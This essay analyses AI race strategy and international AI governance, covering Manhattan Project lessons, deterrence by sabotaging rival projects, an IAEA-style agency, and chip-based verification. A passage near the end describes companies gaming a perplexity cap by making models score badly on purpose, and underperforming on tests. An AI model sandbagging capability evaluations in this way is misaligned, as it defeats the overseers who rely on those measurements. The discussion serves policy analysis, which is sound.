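The scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had a clear goal, and they reached it when they successfully tested a bomb on 16 July 1945. Most AI progress has no such moment. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make America supreme, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in ability. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* goes further and describes the competition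 as a marathon in which each country tries to spread AI through its economy. This can be slow; electricity, for example, took decades to change how factories worked.

The best reason to expect an AI race to end with a winner is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Racing makes sense if this is likely and the winner can keep control of the resulting systems.

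Even the atomic bomb gave the United States less power over its rival than one might expect. The American monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. The arms race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which President Kennedy thought had between a one-in-three and an even chance of escalating to nuclear war.

### Spies and silence

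In a 2022 case study, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the Manhattan Project to test whether secrecy could protect a national AI project's lead, as supporters of such a project often assume. As Hatz summarises it, Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and Ord expects that an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas at a similar rate. Rivals would stay close behind, so a developer who put off safety work until just before the finish would have almost no time to do it.

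The bomb analogy makes the leader's position look more secure than it would be with AI. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they copied it closely for their first test in 1949. But they also had to build reactors and extract plutonium, which took years. Someone who steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

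A government might be better able to protect an AI model's weights than the ideas behind it. The weights are a very large file, so guards can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves the building, but a researcher can leave with a new training method in their head. Protecting the weights would delay rivals somewhat, but not long enough for the leading country to relax its efforts.

Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Hatz also reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy makes an organisation's decisions worse and destroys the trust that later cooperation would need.

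### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project was a race against a German program that made little progress. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since German chemists had discovered fission the year before and the German army had a uranium project. But in 1942 German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. Late in 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around then because the reason for the work was gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

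An opinion piece on Common Dreams uses this history to argue against a second Manhattan Project. The history does not transfer directly, because China's AI industry is real and its best open models are only months behind America's. It is less certain that China is in the same race. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for the think tank RAND, that most reports find Chinese experts expect gradual competition and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A Chinese programme of that kind could still produce dangerous systems, but it would not require an American sprint.

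The history of the Manhattan Project is more useful as advice on how to run an AI project than as an argument against starting one. American leaders had good reason to begin the work, but they let it continue after that reason no longer applied. A government that starts an AI project out of fear of China should decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down and who would look for that evidence.

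### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both hold, China will also understand that an American success would leave it defenceless, and it will have a strong reason to attack first. They add that a hurried project is more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a successful one would concentrate so much power that it could undermine democracy at home.

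They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6, a race by both at 2 and being left behind at 0. It should race if its rival races (2 beats 0) and hold back if its rival holds back (10 beats 6). If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one-third. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 6, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

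The disagreement is therefore mostly about the value of racing alone. Someone who thinks the winner would keep control of its AI, avoid a war and remain a democracy will rate that value high. Katzke and Futerman rate it low because of the three risks they describe.

The argument doesn't account for cases where the two governments hold different beliefs. Wildeford and Delaney think America might gain a decisive lead because China failed to see what was happening in time. In that case racing could work, but announcing the plan as a new Manhattan Project could defeat the purpose by alerting China. The original project was named after a district office of the army engineers, partly because the name didn't reveal what the project was for.

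*The Manhattan Trap* proposes that the two countries verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, arguing that such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That claim is doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most of the leading AI companies plan to automate their own research, and these companies also sell AI to the public. An inspector would therefore have to distinguish a dangerous project from civilian work within the same company.

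### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which bases its plan on the first of those risks. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to sabotage it. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

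Under the deterrence model, a state that rushes to build superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control, which endangers every rival. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. If all states know this, none should try to rush ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of severity. A state would begin with spying, then move to covert interference with a rival's training runs, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is supposed to give the other side a chance to back down. To keep such confrontations limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

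*Superintelligence Strategy* says that the leading AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters each state from trying to dominate through AI. That claim is hard to check, since successful covert sabotage would look like an ordinary technical failure.

### Retaliation and prevention

Under nuclear deterrence, a country may own nuclear weapons for decades without provoking an attack, and the threatened response comes only after someone uses them. Under MAIM, the response comes before the rival has finished building its AI system. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a preventive strike on another country's weapons programme.

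| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM | Strikes on Iraq (1981) and Iran (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence | Work that could lead to a bomb |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds | Before a bomb exists |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Disables the project | Damages the project |
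| What has to survive | Enough weapons to hit back | A way to reach the project | A way to reach the project |
| Could the target reply with nuclear weapons? | Yes | Yes, in the American and Chinese cases | No |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks most of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, early-warning systems can detect it, and the victim knows who attacked. Enough weapons survive for the victim to retaliate, and the retaliation is very likely to succeed. The weapons stay under human control, and both sides understand all this beforehand. By contrast, an advance in AI is gradual, partly hidden and open to interpretation, and a cyberattack may be hard to trace.

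In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja called the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They said a strategy of prevention needs neither a survivable second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. This answers several of the seven objections but gives up the best argument for the nuclear comparison, which is that MAD coincided with decades without a nuclear war between the superpowers. The record of preventive strikes is much less reassuring.

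On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Historians disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's work or sped it up. Syria, by contrast, did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

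The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility spin until they broke, but the country's nuclear programme survived. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In the months after the strikes, international inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A strike can therefore make the next one harder, because it gives the target a reason to hide what is left and keep inspectors out.

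Hendrycks and colleagues also cite American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. That case most resembles the AI rivalry they describe, because it involved a great power and a very large rival, but the United States decided not to attack. Governments have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack.

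### Seeing the project and drawing the line

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies the difficulty of observing a rival's progress as the main weakness of MAIM. As with chip controls, finding a large data centre is easier than telling what its chips are doing. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute compares the problem with 1949, when American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb test. Even with this physical evidence, which a new AI model doesn't leave, some senior Americans refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over.

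Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's own views, calls this circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but couldn't get them without a believable threat. Spying could break the circle, since a government with good sources inside a rival's laboratories can make a believable threat first and ask for inspections later. But the rival can't see how good those sources are, so it may mistake a real threat for a bluff.

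The red line is also unclear. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", as MIRI quotes him. Companies automate a little more of the work with each model, so no single step seems worth a war. MIRI also warns that this line comes very late. There is very little difference between a company whose AI writes most of its software and one whose AI runs the research.

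Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. They point out that no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has specified how much damage would bring a military response. But both sides would notice a blackout, whereas companies want to do more automated research every month, and a rival could cross a vague line without knowing it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country could use mild early sabotage to show a rival where the line is. That would work only if the rival recognised the sabotage as a message and did not mistake it for a fault or the start of a larger attack.

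### Reaching the target in time

In their RAND critique, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller object to the scale of the attacks required. As Mazarr restates the objection, neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a much smaller effort would be enough, because the supply chain for the best AI hardware is fragile and states could block it for months or years.

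Sabotage would probably cause delay in either case. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Suppose the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, the slowest of the estimates given earlier for chips. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of a country's AI chips, efficiency gains would make up the loss in less than six weeks. Destroying 90 percent would set the country back about two years, or less if it bought new chips. The MIRI author has also taken part in exercises where teams play the two governments. Sabotage was common and slowed both sides, but it never stopped either.

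The strategy may only need to cause delay. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off a dangerous race "for some years", until governments can verify an agreement. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts stealing a rival's weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap. By that standard, the best nuclear precedent for the milder steps is Soviet spying at Los Alamos, which shortened America's lead without an attack.

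The remaining requirement is time to act. Israel had more than five years between France's agreement to supply Osirak and the raid. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, 23 years before the United States bombed it. The policy researcher David Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Both estimates are guesses, because nobody has observed an intelligence recursion, but even the longer one would give a government little time to notice, agree on what it had seen and decide to risk a war.

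### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat would change a rival's mind. A state loses its project whether it gives in or defies the threat and suffers the attack, so it might as well continue.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the attempt succeeds. MAIM begins as denial. Suppose a government thinks superintelligence would be worth 100 times the cost of the project. The project is worth starting unless sabotage has at least a 99 percent chance of stopping it. If the government also expects a punishment whenever the project fails, with damage equal to 100 times the project's cost, sabotage needs only about a 50 percent chance of success to make the project not worth starting. Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the punishment,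 which in MAIM is the wider hostilities at the top of the list.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money to protect its data centres, and might choose less alarming research methods. If it refused all talks and dug in, its intentions would at least be clear. These benefits are reasonable, but slowing a race and learning about it is less than the outcome described in the paper's summary, in which "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly".

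They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself, since frightened states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone proposes it. They are right that states will be tempted, but governments can still choose whether to announce the threat. The RAND critics expect an announced threat to leave each side watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to strike if it misreads what the other is doing.

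### Hardening the data centres

In 2026 researchers at RAND moved from criticism to proposing alternatives. Under one, which Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium", America and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep up its own development, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against AI-assisted attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

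Mazarr's practical disagreement with MAIM is about whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals' projects to stay vulnerable to each other and regard heavy protection as a provocation, whereas Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden the data centres.

Both MAIM and RAND can appeal to the Cold War. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty that left their cities almost undefended against missiles, so either side would risk destruction by starting a war. They also put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that neither could gain by striking first. Stability depended on both exposed cities and protected weapons. MAIM treats a data centre like a city, which should stay exposed, while RAND treats it like a missile, which should be protected. The nuclear analogy doesn't show which is right, because a data centre can run both hospital software and military research,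 and so resembles a city in some ways and a missile in others.

The choice between hardening data centres and threatening to attack them depends more on how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one country dominate. If that is right, hardening is sensible and a standing threat of attack is needlessly dangerous. Mazarr also predicted a series of smaller AI-enabled threats, which fits the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks that Britain reported in November. But if using AI to develop better AI did give one country a sudden lead, protected data centres would make that country harder to stop, even if it was losing control of its own system.

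MIRI's essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the gathering of large numbers of chips in one place. Both are easier to detect than a change in how a laboratory does research, and a state that crossed such a line would still be years from superintelligence, so other states would have time to object before anyone considered an attack. The drawback is that governments would have to restrict ordinary commercial computing along with the dangerous kind, and they would probably need a treaty to get rivals to accept the restrictions.

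## An atomic energy agency or an arms treaty for AI

If governments signed a treaty on AI, somebody would have to check that they were keeping it. The usual suggestion is a new body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

OpenAI made the idea popular in May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. Any project above a set level of ability or compute would answer to an international authority, which could inspect its systems, demand audits and restrict how widely it deployed them. Tracking the use of chips and electricity would help make this workable. Weaker models would need no licence. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI could improve each year.

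António Guterres welcomed the idea within weeks, but said that only the UN's member states could create such an agency. In September 2024 his advisory body on AI did not recommend one, but acknowledged that governments might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. In August 2025 the General Assembly instead set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can carry out inspections.

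Altman's proposal has also changed. In February 2026 he was still asking for "something like the IAEA", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* reported from New Delhi. By July he wanted a US-led forum that would set standards and supply AI technology to countries and companies that followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He cited the IAEA alongside aviation rules and financial standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body the same month and hoped an international consensus would follow. In August he used his move away from the daily running of DeepMind to press for independent oversight (Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026)).

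On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). The day before, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). After February's AI summit in India, Brookings judged that the administration might be open to voluntary cooperation, but not to binding rules or new international bodies.

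### What the IAEA does

Most of the IAEA's inspection work resembles auditing. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. It then keeps national accounts and reports changes to the agency. Plant operators take stock periodically, usually once a year, and inspectors check the result with a simple sum:

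material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 2,000, ships 1,900 and finds 592 at the end. Eight kilograms are missing. They may be stuck in the pipes or stolen, or the measurements may be wrong. At a large plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, measurement error alone could reach 80 kilograms, ten times the agency's significant quantity.

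Inspectors therefore don't rely on the accounts alone. They seal containers so that they can tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit, and they leave cameras running in storage areas. They also measure radiation, and they wipe surfaces for dust because a few particles can reveal work the country never declared.

North Korea's case tested the whole procedure. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. They asked to visit two sites where they suspected it had hidden waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, but it left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb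 in 2006.

The inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, but enforcement was harder. The agency can do little to punish a country beyond withdrawing its help, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Hatz finds that critics of an "IAEA for AI" often raise these enforcement problems. They would probably be worse for an AI agency, because its most important cases would involve the United States or China, which both have a veto.

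### The arsenals it does not inspect

Full safeguards apply only to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear states let the IAEA into civilian sites of their choosing, but the agency does not inspect their warheads. The superpowers had about 6,000 warheads between them when the agency opened in 1957, and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

Altman cites the IAEA as evidence that rival powers can govern a dangerous technology together. They did so for civilian nuclear energy, mostly in other countries. His 2023 proposal would instead inspect the strongest developers and leave weak ones alone. An agency that closely copied the IAEA would check that countries such as Belgium and Brazil were not secretly training frontier models, while American and Chinese companies continued as before.

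The superpowers' treaties with each other are a closer precedent. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. This let each side check the other's warhead count without learning much else. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

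Even those inspectors never entered the laboratories where scientists designed the weapons. AI inspectors would have to get closer to the design work, because a company may use the same data centre for research, training and serving customers.

### The Baruch Plan

American officials had doubted from the start that inspection would be enough. In March 1946 a group of advisers including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, argued that inspectors would struggle to find secret bomb work among many legitimate national plants. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any country running its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

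Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added guaranteed punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto in such cases. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning the bomb and destroying their stocks within three months. The veto would remain.

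Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before they could check on anyone. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

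Zaidi and Dafoe, in a 2021 study that Hatz reviews, blame the plan's failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They also caution that this is a single case with a possibly biased record. The episode shows how easily a rival can reject an offer that leaves the other side ahead, but Stalin badly wanted a bomb and might have refused any plan, so we can't conclude that a fairer offer would have worked.

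Current AI proposals invite the same rejection. Both Altman's forum and Hassabis's standards body would start under American leadership, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why China would heed an American body. Anthropic was blunter in May 2026, when it urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead", as quoted by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Four months later, Amodei asked the Security Council for global cooperation. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably ask whether the cooperation was meant to protect the lead. Altman did tell the council that standards should not lock in incumbents, but he seems to have meant companies rather than countries.

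### Why a treaty was possible in 1968

By August 1967 American and Soviet negotiators had put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a 2025 RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the change to mutual vulnerability. Each superpower could now destroy the other, and both had come to see an advantage in keeping the bomb from other countries. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany.

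The treaty also required very little of the superpowers. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but the immediate restrictions fell on other countries. A Chinese-American agreement to stop the best models from spreading would resemble the treaty. An agreement to limit what the two countries build would be more like the strategic arms talks, which produced their first limits only in 1972 and left both sides with thousands of warheads.

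Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. I think they are right about agreements that would limit the leading powers, though not every agreement requires the parties to be equal.

In 1963 the United States had about six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two agreed, along with Britain, to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both, and fallout was harming everyone. A shared fear of losing control of AI, or of terrorists getting hold of it, might also lead unequal rivals to an agreement.

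### Something to count

Arms treaties limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such treaty for AI. NIPP, the American think tank behind their paper, has published the argument that AI is a general-purpose capability and does not suit "count-and-cap verification logic". On this view, countries are really competing over compute, chip factories, talent and energy.

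However, two of those four are fairly easy to count. According to Hatz's summary, Baker concluded in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that checks on AI could become about as manageable as successful nuclear checks, provided they focus on chips and governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published one possible method the same year. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short code that nobody could use to reconstruct the model. The developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, match their fingerprints to the declared runs, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was genuine.

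Random checks can detect a forbidden run even when inspectors examine only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those used (1 − 0.971^100). But if better algorithms cut the number needed to 3,200, as the slowest estimate given earlier implies after two years, the chance falls to 27 percent. Inspectors would then need to examine more than 900 chips to have a 95 percent chance again.

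The calculation assumes that the country has declared all its chips and has not falsified the logs. The hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled into China would make a complete register hard to compile. The IAEA faced the same problem with North Korea's first declaration, which it checked against physical evidence. Chips leave less physical evidence, though sales records and electricity use would help.

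Inspectors also have to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity. This was difficult under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, because a Soviet factory in Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile that closely resembled a banned one. American inspectors stationed at the factory gate used an X-ray scanner to check what came out. Hickey, another scholar in Hatz's review, concludes that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. That is more realistic for data centres, where an operator could separate permitted work from restricted work, than for a model that can do both.

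### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government's number reflected how much doubt it was willing to accept rather than a scientific finding. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

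Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this dispute to introduce three warnings about verifying AI agreements. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping anything.

He first warns that inspectors learn secrets as well as the facts they came for. A missile silo is easy to recognise from a distance, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the plant and may see valuable commercial processes. An AI data centre is large and visible like a silo, but to find out what a training run involved, inspectors might have to learn how a laboratory works and which sites serve the armed forces.

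Better monitoring technology may not solve this. Daley also warns that the same analysis that catches a forbidden run can extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of usage reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. The host also has to worry about what future AI systems could infer from reports it hands over today.

The third concerns domestic politics. Opponents of a complete test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but difficult, and the two sides made opposite assumptions about how difficult it was. Critics of an AI agreement could similarly present every imaginable way of splitting up or hiding a training run as proof that verification had failed.

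Daley expects the three problems to make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a country to restrict access. This leaves more doubt, which domestic critics use to demand more access. He suggests designing the checks so that the host can confirm what inspectors collected, and having both countries test the methods together before their positions harden. Scientists from rival countries did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

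The loop is plausible but not inevitable. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at a missile factory, which would have been unthinkable in 1963. Better instruments helped, but the larger change was that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a deal. The number of visits is also a crude measure of how much a treaty reveals, since three visits with free access might have revealed more than seven guided tours. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the intensity of verification across arms agreements, partly to inform AI governance.

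### Perplexity as a yardstick

Compute measures what goes into a model, and the link between compute and ability keeps changing. Limiting ability directly would avoid this problem if ability could be measured well. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal builds on the speed limit they suggested in 2023. They chose perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested.

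Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave the right word a probability of one-half and then one-eighth would score 4, the same as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words.

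The measure gives a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and can still register improvement after models reach the top score on exams. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) showed that it also improves smoothly as developers use more compute.

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects its use to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for success.

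Companies normally want their models to score well, but a company near a limit would want a worse score. It could train a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping most of the model's skills. Even an honest company could keep improving a model's programming through reinforcement learning without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. By contrast, an operator who wants a uranium sample to measure as less enriched has to dilute it, which makes it less useful for a bomb.

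Outside testers could make cheating harder by choosing secret passages and testing the model before its reinforcement learning begins. Perplexity would then be a fair check on the first stage of training, but it would reveal little about the finished product. Hassabis would instead define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of tests. Such tests can cover skills that perplexity misses, but a company could still make its model underperform on them. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which it might do until it also required companies to slow down.

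### Aviation, telecoms and finance

Horowitz and Kahn would look instead to the bodies that set international standards for aviation and telecommunications. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes safety standards and audits how well governments apply them. It can't ground an airline, but the United States and the European Union can keep out carriers from countries with poor oversight. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Countries mostly cooperate because they want their planes to land abroad and their signals to get through.

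This suits commercial AI better than an inspectorate does. A company that wants to sell a model in 50 countries would rather pass one set of tests than 50. OpenAI already takes part in the work of the International Organization for Standardization, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. But the aviation treaty does not apply to military aircraft, and members of the telecoms union keep their freedom over military radio, so these bodies are no better a model than the IAEA for dealing with competition between armed forces.

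The heads of the leading companies each want to copy a different regulator. Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block a model. Hassabis prefers a version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Under his plan, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass review before anyone could deploy it in the American market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Axios reports a fear that such schemes would entrench the big companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to get through certification.

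FINRA has power over stockbrokers because they need its approval to do business with the American public. The threat of being shut out of that market would also work on a foreign AI company that wants American customers. It would have much less effect on a developer in Beijing who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

### Rules at home

In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October 2026, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The IAEA's methods support their argument, because its inspectors check accounts that each government has already collected from its own plants and would have little to audit without domestic reporting. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts with domestic regulation. He proposes that governments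 require risk assessments and reports on data-centre use, and that an international agency then harmonise and monitor the national systems.

The United States has little domestic AI oversight for an international agency or treaty to build on. Ferguson notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal rule-making body for AI, and that the government's main AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million. The order that Trump signed on 2 June only asks companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review.

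Domestic law can also hinder an international deal. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act while the Baruch Plan was still under discussion, and the act's secrecy rules shut out even Britain. A national AI law would therefore do more to help a later treaty if it let officials share test results and incident reports with other governments.

### Ferguson's case for a deal now

Ferguson thinks there is no time to build up from domestic rules. He compares the present with the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s, and fears that China will act before America can use its lead in AI. China's most likely target would be Taiwan, because of TSMC's chip factories. Instead of invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to object. To avoid such a crisis, Ferguson wants the two countries to agree on AI arms control and use their dominance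 to stop models like Mythos from spreading.

He argues that China should want to negotiate because it is behind and therefore exposed, but he also acknowledges that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits on their strategic forces until they had caught up, which suggests otherwise. A trailing country may welcome limits on the leader, but it has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. The NIPP argument rests on the opposite assumption, that China would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. In either case, the terms would matter more than China's willingness to talk.

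Ferguson is more persuasive about American interests. The United States now spends more on interest payments than on defence, and the war with Iran used up munitions that will take many months to replace. A conflict over Taiwan could also cut off the chips that America's lead in AI depends on. The United States therefore has reasons to accept some restraint even if it expects to stay ahead.

His plan to contain Mythos-level models has probably come too late. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and in July Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate. Any AI equivalent would have to cover models well beyond those people can already download, so its drafters would have to guess what those models will be able to do.

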